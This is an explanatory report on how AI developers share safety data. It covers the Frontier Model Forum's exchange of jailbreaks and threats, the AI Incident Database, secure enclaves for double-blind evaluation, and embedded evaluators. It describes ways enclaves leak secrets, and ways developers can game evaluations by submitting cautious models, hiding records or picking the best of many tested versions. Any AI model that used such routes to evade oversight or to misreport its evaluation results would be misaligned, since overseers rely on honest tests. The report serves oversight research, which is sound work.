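When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to set up secure ways to share safety information. Its staff then spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers deciding what to cover. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also describes early trials in which the Forum alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

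All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; harmful examples planted in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers; technical signs of an attack |
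| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; acting autonomously |

The agreement therefore covers jailbreaks and findings from dangerous-capability evaluations, but few ordinary incident records. Air Canada's chatbot error would not qualify.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents. Members may also use the information to generate training examples that correct a known weakness. That use is probably the hardest to police, because the engineers who train a model to resist a jailbreak may also work on making it more capable. The Forum's public descriptions of the information-sharing agreement do not mention audits or penalties.

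The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

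Some useful sharing probably happened. Members had little reason to negotiate for a year over an exchange they did not mean to use, and Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed taking part in the Forum's exchange about model copying. But outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved, because the Forum has not published how many records members exchanged, how many members contributed, how quickly warnings arrived or how many flaws recipients fixed as a result.

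Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the agreement but gives no figures on its use either. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, but no statistics on sharing. Totals would be fairly safe to release, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "Members submitted 40 jailbreaks this year, and recipients confirmed that 12 worked on their own models."

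### What the Forum has paid for and written

The Forum's grants are better documented than its information exchange. The Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. According to the annual report, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which its creators planned to release after a review of its information hazards. Several AI developers shared the cost of data that each could use. But donors also contributed, so the fund does not show that developers would pay for enough evaluations by themselves.

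The Forum has also begun to address differing definitions. In November 2026 it released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens the scale to the system security teams use to score software flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists the same four factors as Anthropic's earlier scale, including how much capability the jailbreak adds and how easy it is to discover.

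The scale will be useful only if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, which the Forum says it still has to test. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December. The announcement quotes executives from five of the six members supporting the scale, but nobody from Meta.

### The AI Incident Database

By contrast, anyone can read or download the AI Incident Database, or submit a report to it. Most of its material comes from the press. Its numbered incidents passed 1,200 in late 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than in the previous year. Even if it added only 233 incidents a year, the database would contain more than 1,400 by December 2026.

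McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that the *Guardian* relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale, and that the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the database's work. That framework prompted two international standards bodies to work on incident standards. Researchers have also used the database's records to develop ways of classifying failures.

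Records drawn from the press overrepresent striking events, because those are the events journalists tend to write about. A rise in deepfake fraud reports could reflect more fraud, more interest from editors, or both. The database is therefore more useful for showing that a kind of harm exists than for measuring how common it is.

McGregor meant the database to be one part of a federation, and he named the organisation behind it the Responsible AI Collaborative to signal that it should not work alone. Eight years later, he writes that the federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped", mainly because companies fear liability. He is now working with Arcadia Impact on how companies could use incident data internally without adding to their legal risk.

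| | Frontier Model Forum's exchange | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies records? | Six developers | Mostly journalists, through published reports |
| Who can read them? | The same six developers | Anyone |
| What is the main content? | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Events that harmed people or nearly did |
| Can outsiders check it? | No | Yes, incident by incident |
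| What is usually missing? | Ordinary incidents | Model versions, causes and the size of losses |

A developer looking for a new jailbreak would get little from the database, and an insurer can get nothing from the Forum's exchange. Nobody runs a clearinghouse where companies that deploy AI share detailed records of ordinary failures with each other.

### Who contributes in cybersecurity?

In 1998 the US government encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, through which companies could warn each other about cyberattacks. Banks opened theirs in 1999, and most major industries now have one.

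Free riding is a familiar problem for these centres. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2014) modelled the banks' centre and argued that its membership rules could lead to free riding or to no sharing at all. It proposed combining membership with insurance against hacking, to give members a direct stake in one another's security. *To Share or Not to Share* (Mermoud and colleagues, 2019) surveyed members of a Swiss centre and found that those who expected something in return tended to share more. The survey can't show which came first, because members who share a lot may get more back and come to expect it.

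A clearinghouse open to everyone does not necessarily produce new information. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues studied a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that formed in 2020 to block websites exploiting the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the entries on its blocklist came from existing industry sources. Volunteers also submitted websites they had found themselves, but many failed an automatic check that required several security products to have already flagged the site. The check kept false alarms low but also excluded the newest finds.

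Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the sites on the group's list were related to Covid-19. These were the most valuable part of the list because existing defences had already detected only 25.1% of them when the group added them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could likewise collect many that existing defences already detect if it accepted only those that matched a known pattern.

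Researchers can measure whether sharing works. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) followed more than 28,000 infected web addresses that a nonprofit had reported to 41 organisations. The reports led to quick clean-ups and made reinfection less likely, though long-standing infections took much longer to remove. The study found little evidence that a single batch of reports made the organisations faster at clean-ups in general. The Forum could run a similar study by recording whether a shared jailbreak still worked on each member's models a month later.

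Rivals sometimes share attack data freely. *The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) contrasts antivirus companies, which routinely exchanged samples of malicious software, with the companies that banks hired to take down fake banking websites. The antivirus companies competed on other things, such as how well their products worked. The takedown companies kept their lists of fake sites secret from each other, so many sites stayed up longer because the company responsible did not know about them.

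A jailbreak is much like a virus sample. Each developer needs it to protect its own customers, and few customers would choose a chatbot because its maker has collected more jailbreaks. Developers may therefore find it easier to share jailbreaks than evaluation results, which reveal how capable an unreleased model is.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute data. In 2014 its founders required each member to supply at least 1,000 new malware samples a day. Such a quota is easy to meet with samples of little use, and the Alliance later adopted a points system that also rewards context, such as how an attacker used the malware.

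### Why nuclear companies take part

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, so nothing serious followed. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned that operators elsewhere needed new instructions, but the warning did not reach them. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

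American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It collects reports of unusual events at plants, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends the lessons to its members. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies inspects each plant and gives it a confidential grade from 1 to 5. The chief executives see one another's grades at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

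The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*, and the companies' financial ties add to the pressure on them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's plant, and the contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor.

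INPO's influence has limits. It repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the problems continued until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Unplanned shutdowns across the industry fell steeply in INPO's first two decades, but the regulator also became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement.

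AI developers have weaker reasons to submit to this kind of review. Most nuclear companies at the time sold electricity in their own regions and did not compete for customers. An accident at one plant could also have shut down all the others. No law makes Google pay for a disaster that OpenAI causes. A joint insurer could recreate some of the incentive, but its members would first need to agree on how to measure risk, and current incident records are too poor for that.

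### Insurers' attempts to pool losses

Insurers have tried to pool data on cyber losses because each sees too few large losses to set premiums with confidence. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security brought insurers and company security officers together to design an anonymous database of cyber incidents. The group agreed on 16 categories of data to collect, but getting companies to submit data proved harder, and the database never opened.

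In 2021, seven large insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to combine and analyse their own data. Insurers already have the records they need, because customers have to describe a loss to make a claim. But pooled claims leave out uninsured losses, near misses and losses below the deductible.

Banks have gone furthest in pooling data. In 2002 a group of them founded ORX, an association that collects records of losses from fraud, errors and system failures. Members submit losses of €20,000 or more in a standard format and get anonymous data from the whole group in return. International banking rules gave banks another reason to join, because those that wanted to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses had to include outside data.

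AI insurers could copy ORX fairly easily. They would need to agree on a minimum loss to report, a short list of causes, and a field for the model and version. They could start with claims they already handle under other policies. An insurer with many AI customers might refuse to join, since its larger collection of claims helps it set better prices than its rivals. The others could offer it lower fees or more detailed data.

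### Making members contribute

An example with invented figures shows why a contribution rule can help. Suppose a developer must spend $100,000 on engineers' and lawyers' time to prepare a record that is worth $50,000 to each of five other members. Without a rule, sharing the record would give the other members $250,000 in benefits and leave the developer with only the cost. If members must submit one record to receive the other five, the developer spends $100,000 and gets records worth $250,000.

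The rule can also drive out the member with the most to offer. A developer with a very robust model has less to learn from the others' attacks. It might get only $10,000 of value from each record it receives, or $50,000 in all, and would do better to leave. The others could pay it to stay. If each of the five gave it $20,000, its total benefit would rise to $150,000, leaving it $50,000 ahead, and the others would still gain.

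Members can also meet a quota by submitting poor records. A severity scale would help, since the clearinghouse could then count only jailbreaks above a certain score.

The table compares five design choices with what the Forum has made public about its own practice.

| Choice | Why it helps | Drawback | The Forum's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require contributions | Reduces free riding | Encourages padding and may drive out strong members | Members must intend to contribute to its work, but it mentions no quota |
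| Offer tiers of membership | Keeps working attacks in a small group while others get summaries | Some defenders learn less | Exchange open only to the six members |
| Keep the scope narrow | Limits noise and legal risk | Leaves out most incidents | Three categories |
| Employ independent staff | Lets someone other than a rival check records | Costs more | Its own staff, but a board of members' executives |
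| Publish statistics | Shows outsiders whether sharing works | Takes work, and small totals could identify a member | None on sharing |

The Forum makes a good case for narrow scope, arguing that clear categories bring together people working on the same problem, while vague ones send them large amounts of material they cannot use. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, similarly told Congress to favour useful signals over volume and to build on existing channels, including the ISACs, instead of creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in that advice. The advice is sound for jailbreaks, but it offers little to an airline with 40 complaints about its chatbot, because no existing channel collects such complaints.

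A clearinghouse's staff need enough independence to tell members things they do not want to hear. The Forum's six board members are all employees of its member companies, mostly in policy roles, and its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. INPO's board also comes from its members, but INPO has several hundred staff and routinely grades the companies that fund it, which the Forum does not do.

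Lobbying is a related problem. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, was poorly suited to host it because the group also lobbied against regulation. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that association anyway. The Forum says it has a policy against lobbying, which should make it somewhat easier for governments to trust.

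### Small clubs and outsiders

The main objection to the Forum is that it helps the companies that need help least. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Smaller developers and companies that build products on open-weight models have fewer people to find jailbreaks, so a warning about a common flaw might be worth more to them than to Google. If membership also makes a developer look safer to customers, it may give members a commercial advantage.

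Defenders of small clubs can cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to provide shared goods because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if one stops contributing. A small group is also less likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a record in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members and 45% with 60.

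The argument for limiting sharing to six companies is strong for working jailbreaks but weak for everything else, because a leaked severity score or a description of a fixed flaw does little damage. In March 2025 the Forum proposed a similar distinction for biological evaluations, dividing results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that should stay private. A clearinghouse could send jailbreak prompts to a small group, share detection rules with any developer that passes a basic security check, and publish yearly totals.

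The Forum plans to try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore exchanges with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Starting with other frontier developers makes sense because their models face the same attacks, but this would not help a start-up with ten employees.

Fees can exclude small organizations that the rules allow to join. The ISAC for US state and local governments began charging members after its federal funding ended in September 2025. Towns with no security staff are the members most likely to drop out and the most likely to need the warnings. An AI clearinghouse could base its fees on revenue, so that the largest developers would pay most of the cost.

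### Will the planned standards body hold safety data?

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

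*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Reports of the plan do not say that the body will collect or share safety data. The incident reports could go to the new body, a government agency or the public.

The proposed body might also acquire evaluation results by testing models itself. The working group is still debating this, according to a Chinese account of the plan, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the body does test models, it will hold some of the most sensitive results in the industry. The same article reports that the membership rules are undecided, that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and that some people in the industry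 fear the body will shut out competitors.

The three companies modeled the new AI body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Brokerage firms must send FINRA regular data on customer complaints, and it runs a free public website where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary history. An AI version of that system would be a much fuller clearinghouse than anything the Forum has described. But FINRA can demand those records because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a government agency supervises how it uses its powers. A developer, by contrast, could leave the new AI body if it disliked the reporting rules.

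## Can escrow or secure enclaves let others use data without receiving it?

People who want safety-relevant data often need only the answer to a question about it. A developer deciding whether to buy a set of jailbreaks wants to know how many of them work, and an insurer may need only a model's score on a test. A trustworthy intermediary could pass on the answer without giving them the data. The intermediary can be a neutral expert, a specially designed chip, or an evaluator who works inside the developer's offices.

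### Escrow with a neutral expert

In escrow, a third party holds data or money and releases it only once both sides have met agreed conditions. Take the earlier set of 400 attack prompts, which is worth $200,000 to a developer if the attacks are fresh. A sale through an expert could go like this:

1. The tester gives the expert the prompts, and the developer pays $150,000 into an account that the expert controls.
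2. The developer gives the expert a confidential list of the jailbreaks it already knows.
3. The expert runs the prompts on the developer's model and reports, for example, that 310 of the 400 work and that 280 of those are new to the developer.
4. If the developer accepts, the expert sends it the prompts and pays the tester. If it declines, the expert returns the money and deletes the prompts.

The developer learns a set's quality before it pays, so it no longer has to offer the average price for fresh and stale sets. It also cannot take the prompts without paying. The confidential list stops it from claiming later that it already knew about the flaws.

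Both sides have to trust the expert, who sees everything and could copy it, leak it or lose it to hackers. The expert may also favour the developer, because there are few frontier developers and the expert depends on their repeat business, while a tester may sell only once. Even an honest expert's report can reveal too much if it names the tactic behind the prompts.

The third step is the hardest to arrange, because the developer can record any prompts the expert sends to its servers. The expert could avoid this by running a private copy of the model, but developers guard their models closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model to keep a test secret.

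### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs agreed code on data which the machine's operator cannot read. It can do some of the expert's work without a person seeing the data. Trask and colleagues describe how current enclaves provide this protection, which has four main parts:

1. **Isolation.** The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
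2. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the system takes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. Anyone can then check which software is running.
3. **Encrypted inputs.** Once each party has checked the hashes, it sends its data in a form that only that enclave can decrypt.
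4. **Limited outputs.** The software releases only the result that both parties agreed to, and the enclave then shuts down.

In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the two balances and outputs the name of the richer person. Each checks that the enclave is running that program, then sends it their balance.

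A matching hash shows that the software is the version the parties expected, but not that it is safe. For instance, if the software let an administrator log in remotely, the administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the hashes. The parties therefore need to read the source code, build the software from it and confirm that their build has the same hash, or pay someone they trust to do this.

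Enclaves still require trust, but they change whom the parties have to trust. Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of their chips' software secret, so users have to trust those layers without inspecting them. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat.

### A secret test meets a secret model

Suppose a tester has 500 secret multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and a developer has a secret model. The tester does not want the developer to train on the questions, and the developer does not want anyone to copy the model.

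The developer first supplies a fake model that accepts questions and returns answers in the same format as the real one. The tester uses it to write a program that asks all 500 questions, compares the answers with the key and counts the matches. Both sides read and approve the program. The tester then sends the questions and key to the enclave, the developer sends the model, and the program runs. The enclave releases only the score, "310 of 500", or 62%.

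The code may also contain secrets. A developer might want to hide how its model generates answers, while the tester needs to be sure that the hidden code will not send the test questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include operations such as addition, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave.

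Releasing only the score protects both secrets but makes the result hard to check. If the model refused 60 questions and the program marked them wrong, the tester might conclude that the model knew less than it did. The two sides could agree to release the number of refusals as well. Written answers are harder to handle because either a second AI model has to mark them inside the enclave or the tester has to receive them.

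### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has run the main pilots. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. In 2026 OpenMined worked with Google DeepMind on two tests of a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one with prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts.

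| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts from MLCommons; a private set on harmful content in Singapore |
| Hardware | One type of Nvidia chip (H100) on Microsoft's cloud | The same type of chip on Google's cloud |
| Did either side have a real secret at stake? | No | Yes, both did |

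The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test. This suggests that staff time costs more than computing, particularly because the 28 minutes covered only five rows of data and left out the legal work.

The 2026 pilots were a much stronger test because both sides had confidential material to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and judged them themselves, rather than receiving only a score. AVERI therefore still had to handle the responses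 safely.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The parties also relied on Google's own service to check the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. The prompts were much safer than they would have been on an ordinary Google server, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would want a different company to run the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* lists 30 authors, half of them with a Google affiliation. The paper shows that the method can run, but it gives no safety scores, so readers can't tell what the method revealed about Gemini.

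Neither pilot's report gives a price. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves for testing frontier models. The grant paid for development as well as trials, so dividing it by the number of pilots would overstate the cost of a test. Enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, according to Nvidia, which sells the chips.

The technology is also spreading outside safety testing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Microsoft offers a service that runs language models in enclaves, and that Anthropic has published a design for one. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers' and data owners' assets. As ordinary customers pay for the engineering, enclaves should become cheaper for evaluators.

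### Bargaining inside an enclave

The pilots tested models, but an enclave could also host a sale. In the game described earlier, a seller shows nothing because the buyer could take whatever it sees. Stephenson and colleagues propose sending AI agents into an enclave to negotiate instead:

1. The seller gives its agent the full information.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
3. The buyer's agent inspects the information, and the two agents bargain over a price.
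4. If both accept, the enclave releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either refuses, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the information and the record of the negotiation.

The seller can show the whole set because the enclave can erase everything the buyer's agent saw. In the model, the agents split the gain from trade equally, so the tester's set sells for $150,000, the price the seller could not get without an enclave.

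A developer's agent probably couldn't judge the prompts just by reading them. It would have to run them, so the developer's model would have to be in the enclave too, as Gemini was in the 2026 pilots.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. Suppose the developer's agent means to offer $150,000 but misjudges. If it offers too little, the tester's agent refuses and a good deal is lost. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss. When offers are as likely to be too low as too high, half of the sales fail.

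The buyer could tell its agent to offer a little extra to save some of these deals. By the paper's calculation, this benefits the buyer only if the seller gets less than half of the value. But the paper's bargaining rule always gives the seller more than half, so the buyer would spend more on the extra payments than it would gain from the saved deals.

Several of the researchers have commercial ties to the technology. Two work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and another works at Teleport and at Flashbots, which builds enclave-based tools for cryptocurrency trading. These ties are a reason to examine the security assumptions, though they do not make the mathematics wrong.

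### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

A company that runs an enclave might break into it if the secret were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves run by different companies, so that any k of them could rebuild it together but a smaller group would learn nothing. (In the earlier game, k meant something else.)

Let v be the value of the secret to the conspirators, who share it equally, and let C be the penalty each pays if someone detects the plot. Each conspirator has an independent chance p of giving the plot away, so the chance that all k go undetected is (1 − p)ᵏ. Conspiring does not pay if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

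(1 − p)ᵏ × v/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C

Rearranging this gives the most valuable secret the arrangement can protect:

v ≤ C × k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

The paper gives the same limit, but the inequality just before it is inconsistent with it. The inequality puts the chance of detection at pᵏ, which would make larger conspiracies harder to detect.

The table uses p = 0.3. The last column gives the penalty needed to protect the tester's $200,000 set.

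| Companies that must conspire (k) | Chance that nobody detects them | Most valuable secret protected | Penalty needed for a $200,000 secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.43C | $467,000 |
| 2 | 49% | 2.1C | $96,000 |
| 3 | 34% | 5.7C | $35,000 |

Adding companies helps in two ways, because each conspirator gets a smaller share and the plot is more likely to come to light.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a real system could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume that three of five companies would have to conspire, that each has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plot alone, and that larger plots are disproportionately easy to detect. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion because they assume a company caught cheating would lose its whole enclave business. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". If larger plots were not disproportionately easy to detect, the estimate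 would fall to about $340 million.

Both limits are far above the price of any known jailbreak, but a jailbreak's price is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A terrorist group might value a method for getting help with a biological weapon far more than the developer that wants to fix the flaw does. The formula also applies only to attackers with a business to lose, such as a cloud company, and not to a foreign intelligence agency that breaks into one.

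### Can AI agents judge what they are buying?

The bargaining scheme depends on agents that can value information and protect their owners' interests. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) point out that an agent can read something in full and still misjudge it.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot will leak customer data this year. A seller has a test report that would raise the estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the developer has since fixed part of the problem, which would lower the estimate to 20%. If the insurer's agent pays according to how much a document improves its forecast, the seller earns more by offering the report without mentioning the fix.

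Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would let the agent buy further information to help it judge the first offer, then more to help it judge that information, up to a set limit. The agent also has to remember what it buys when making later decisions. In their example, an agent choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. If it also learns that boiling removes the toxins, it will choose boiled legumes as long as it remembers this, but it will still choose rice if it uses the fact only to decide which of the first two facts to buy.

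They prove that a perfectly rational buyer who has not yet seen the offers could not do better with any other method that follows the same purchasing rules. They have also built a working server for such a market but report no experiment with it. Real agents are not perfectly rational. An agent running on the buyer's own computer could also leak what it reads, so the scheme would still need something like an enclave.

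*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives some evidence on how AI agents trade when one side knows more than the other. The researchers simulated 600 markets for expert services, in which the expert knows better than the customer what treatment the customer needs. They ran each combination of three sets of market rules and four kinds of instruction 50 times.

The agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. Where experts competed, self-interested agents charged 8 for each of two treatments, while agents that valued overall efficiency charged 2 and 6. A seller of jailbreaks would therefore need to word its agent's instructions carefully. In one part of the experiment, customers could expect to lose money whatever goal the expert agents had. The experiment involved services, not data, so its prices are weak evidence of what an agent would pay for a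 dataset.

### Do agents know when they are safe?

An agent that shares secrets freely inside an enclave should be careful outside one. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether agents can tell if they are inside one. They gave 10 language models the role of an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Each model tried to sell 10 inventions in four situations, with five runs for each invention in each situation, or 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

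| What the researchers told the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

The failed check made all 10 models reveal less. After the passed check, seven models revealed more than they had on the bare claim and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.569 to 0.163.

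Two of these results count against the bargaining scheme. Just telling an agent that it was in an enclave raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest buyer might get secrets by lying. Even after the check passed, the agents revealed less than half of the invention on average, whereas the theory predicts they would reveal all of it.

The experiment did not use a real enclave, and the attestation results were fake. Bottazzi and Park also assume that agents reveal more because they feel safer, but an agent that reveals more may just be a bad negotiator. Newer models may behave differently.

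The owner can use ordinary software to verify the attestation before sending the agent any secrets, as each side was meant to do in the 2026 pilots, and then instruct the agent to disclose everything. This is simpler than teaching agents to recognise an enclave, and it deals with the risk of a fake one, but the agent may still hold back out of caution.

### What enclaves cannot fix

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, some by measuring a chip's behaviour and others by tampering with the machine. In 2025 academics showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. This weakens the argument that a cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to break into an enclave. The weakness matters most when the cloud company is also one of the parties. Larger models run on many chips at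 once, and the timing of messages between the chips may reveal how the model works.

Repeated queries can reveal much more than a single score. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose each of 27 versions would average 62% on tests like the 500-question one. If their errors are independent, luck alone would give the best of them about 66%. An evaluator could also abuse repeated access by asking the hidden model enough questions to train a copy on its answers. Limiting the number of runs helps with both problems.

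Bargaining can leak information in the same way. If a sale fails when the buyer's agent has a budget of $100,000 but succeeds at $150,000, the buyer has learned roughly what the seller's agent would accept. The buyer learns something even from one refusal. The seller could charge for each attempt or refuse to negotiate twice over the same data.

Attestation identifies the code an enclave runs but cannot show that the data is true. A company could load 1,000 incident records and leave out the 50 most embarrassing, or submit a more cautious model than the one its customers use. For models, the enclave could publish a hash of the version it tested, and the developer could later show that its public service runs the same version. For incident records, the only check may be a human auditor. An escrow expert could compare a sample of 50 records with the company's original logs, or call the customers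 involved.

An enclave protects data only while the data stays inside it. Once a developer has bought 400 jailbreaks and taken them out, it can copy them, pass them to a partner or lose them to hackers. The owner of test questions can avoid this by never releasing them and charging for each test. That works less well for jailbreaks, because engineers usually want to read an attack before they fix the flaw.

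### Evaluators inside the company

An enclave lets outsiders run only the queries that both sides have approved. An evaluator working inside the company can also ask follow-up questions, read internal messages and notice that a test was badly designed. The data still stays on the company's systems, and the public gets the evaluator's conclusions.

Anthropic began such an arrangement in autumn 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also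 encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, since a public complaint from METR could embarrass it more than the redacted text would have.

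Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Using several evaluators brings in different skills and makes it harder for a company to pressure them all. But if each sees only part of the company, they could all miss a problem that spans two areas.

Critics doubt that METR, a small nonprofit, can restrain a company as large as Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses these ties, which might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client, and says it shares a building with some AI developers' staff.

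Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The ban on vetoes and METR's right to criticise redactions address part of the objection, because they make it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad report. They do not address the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove its examiners.

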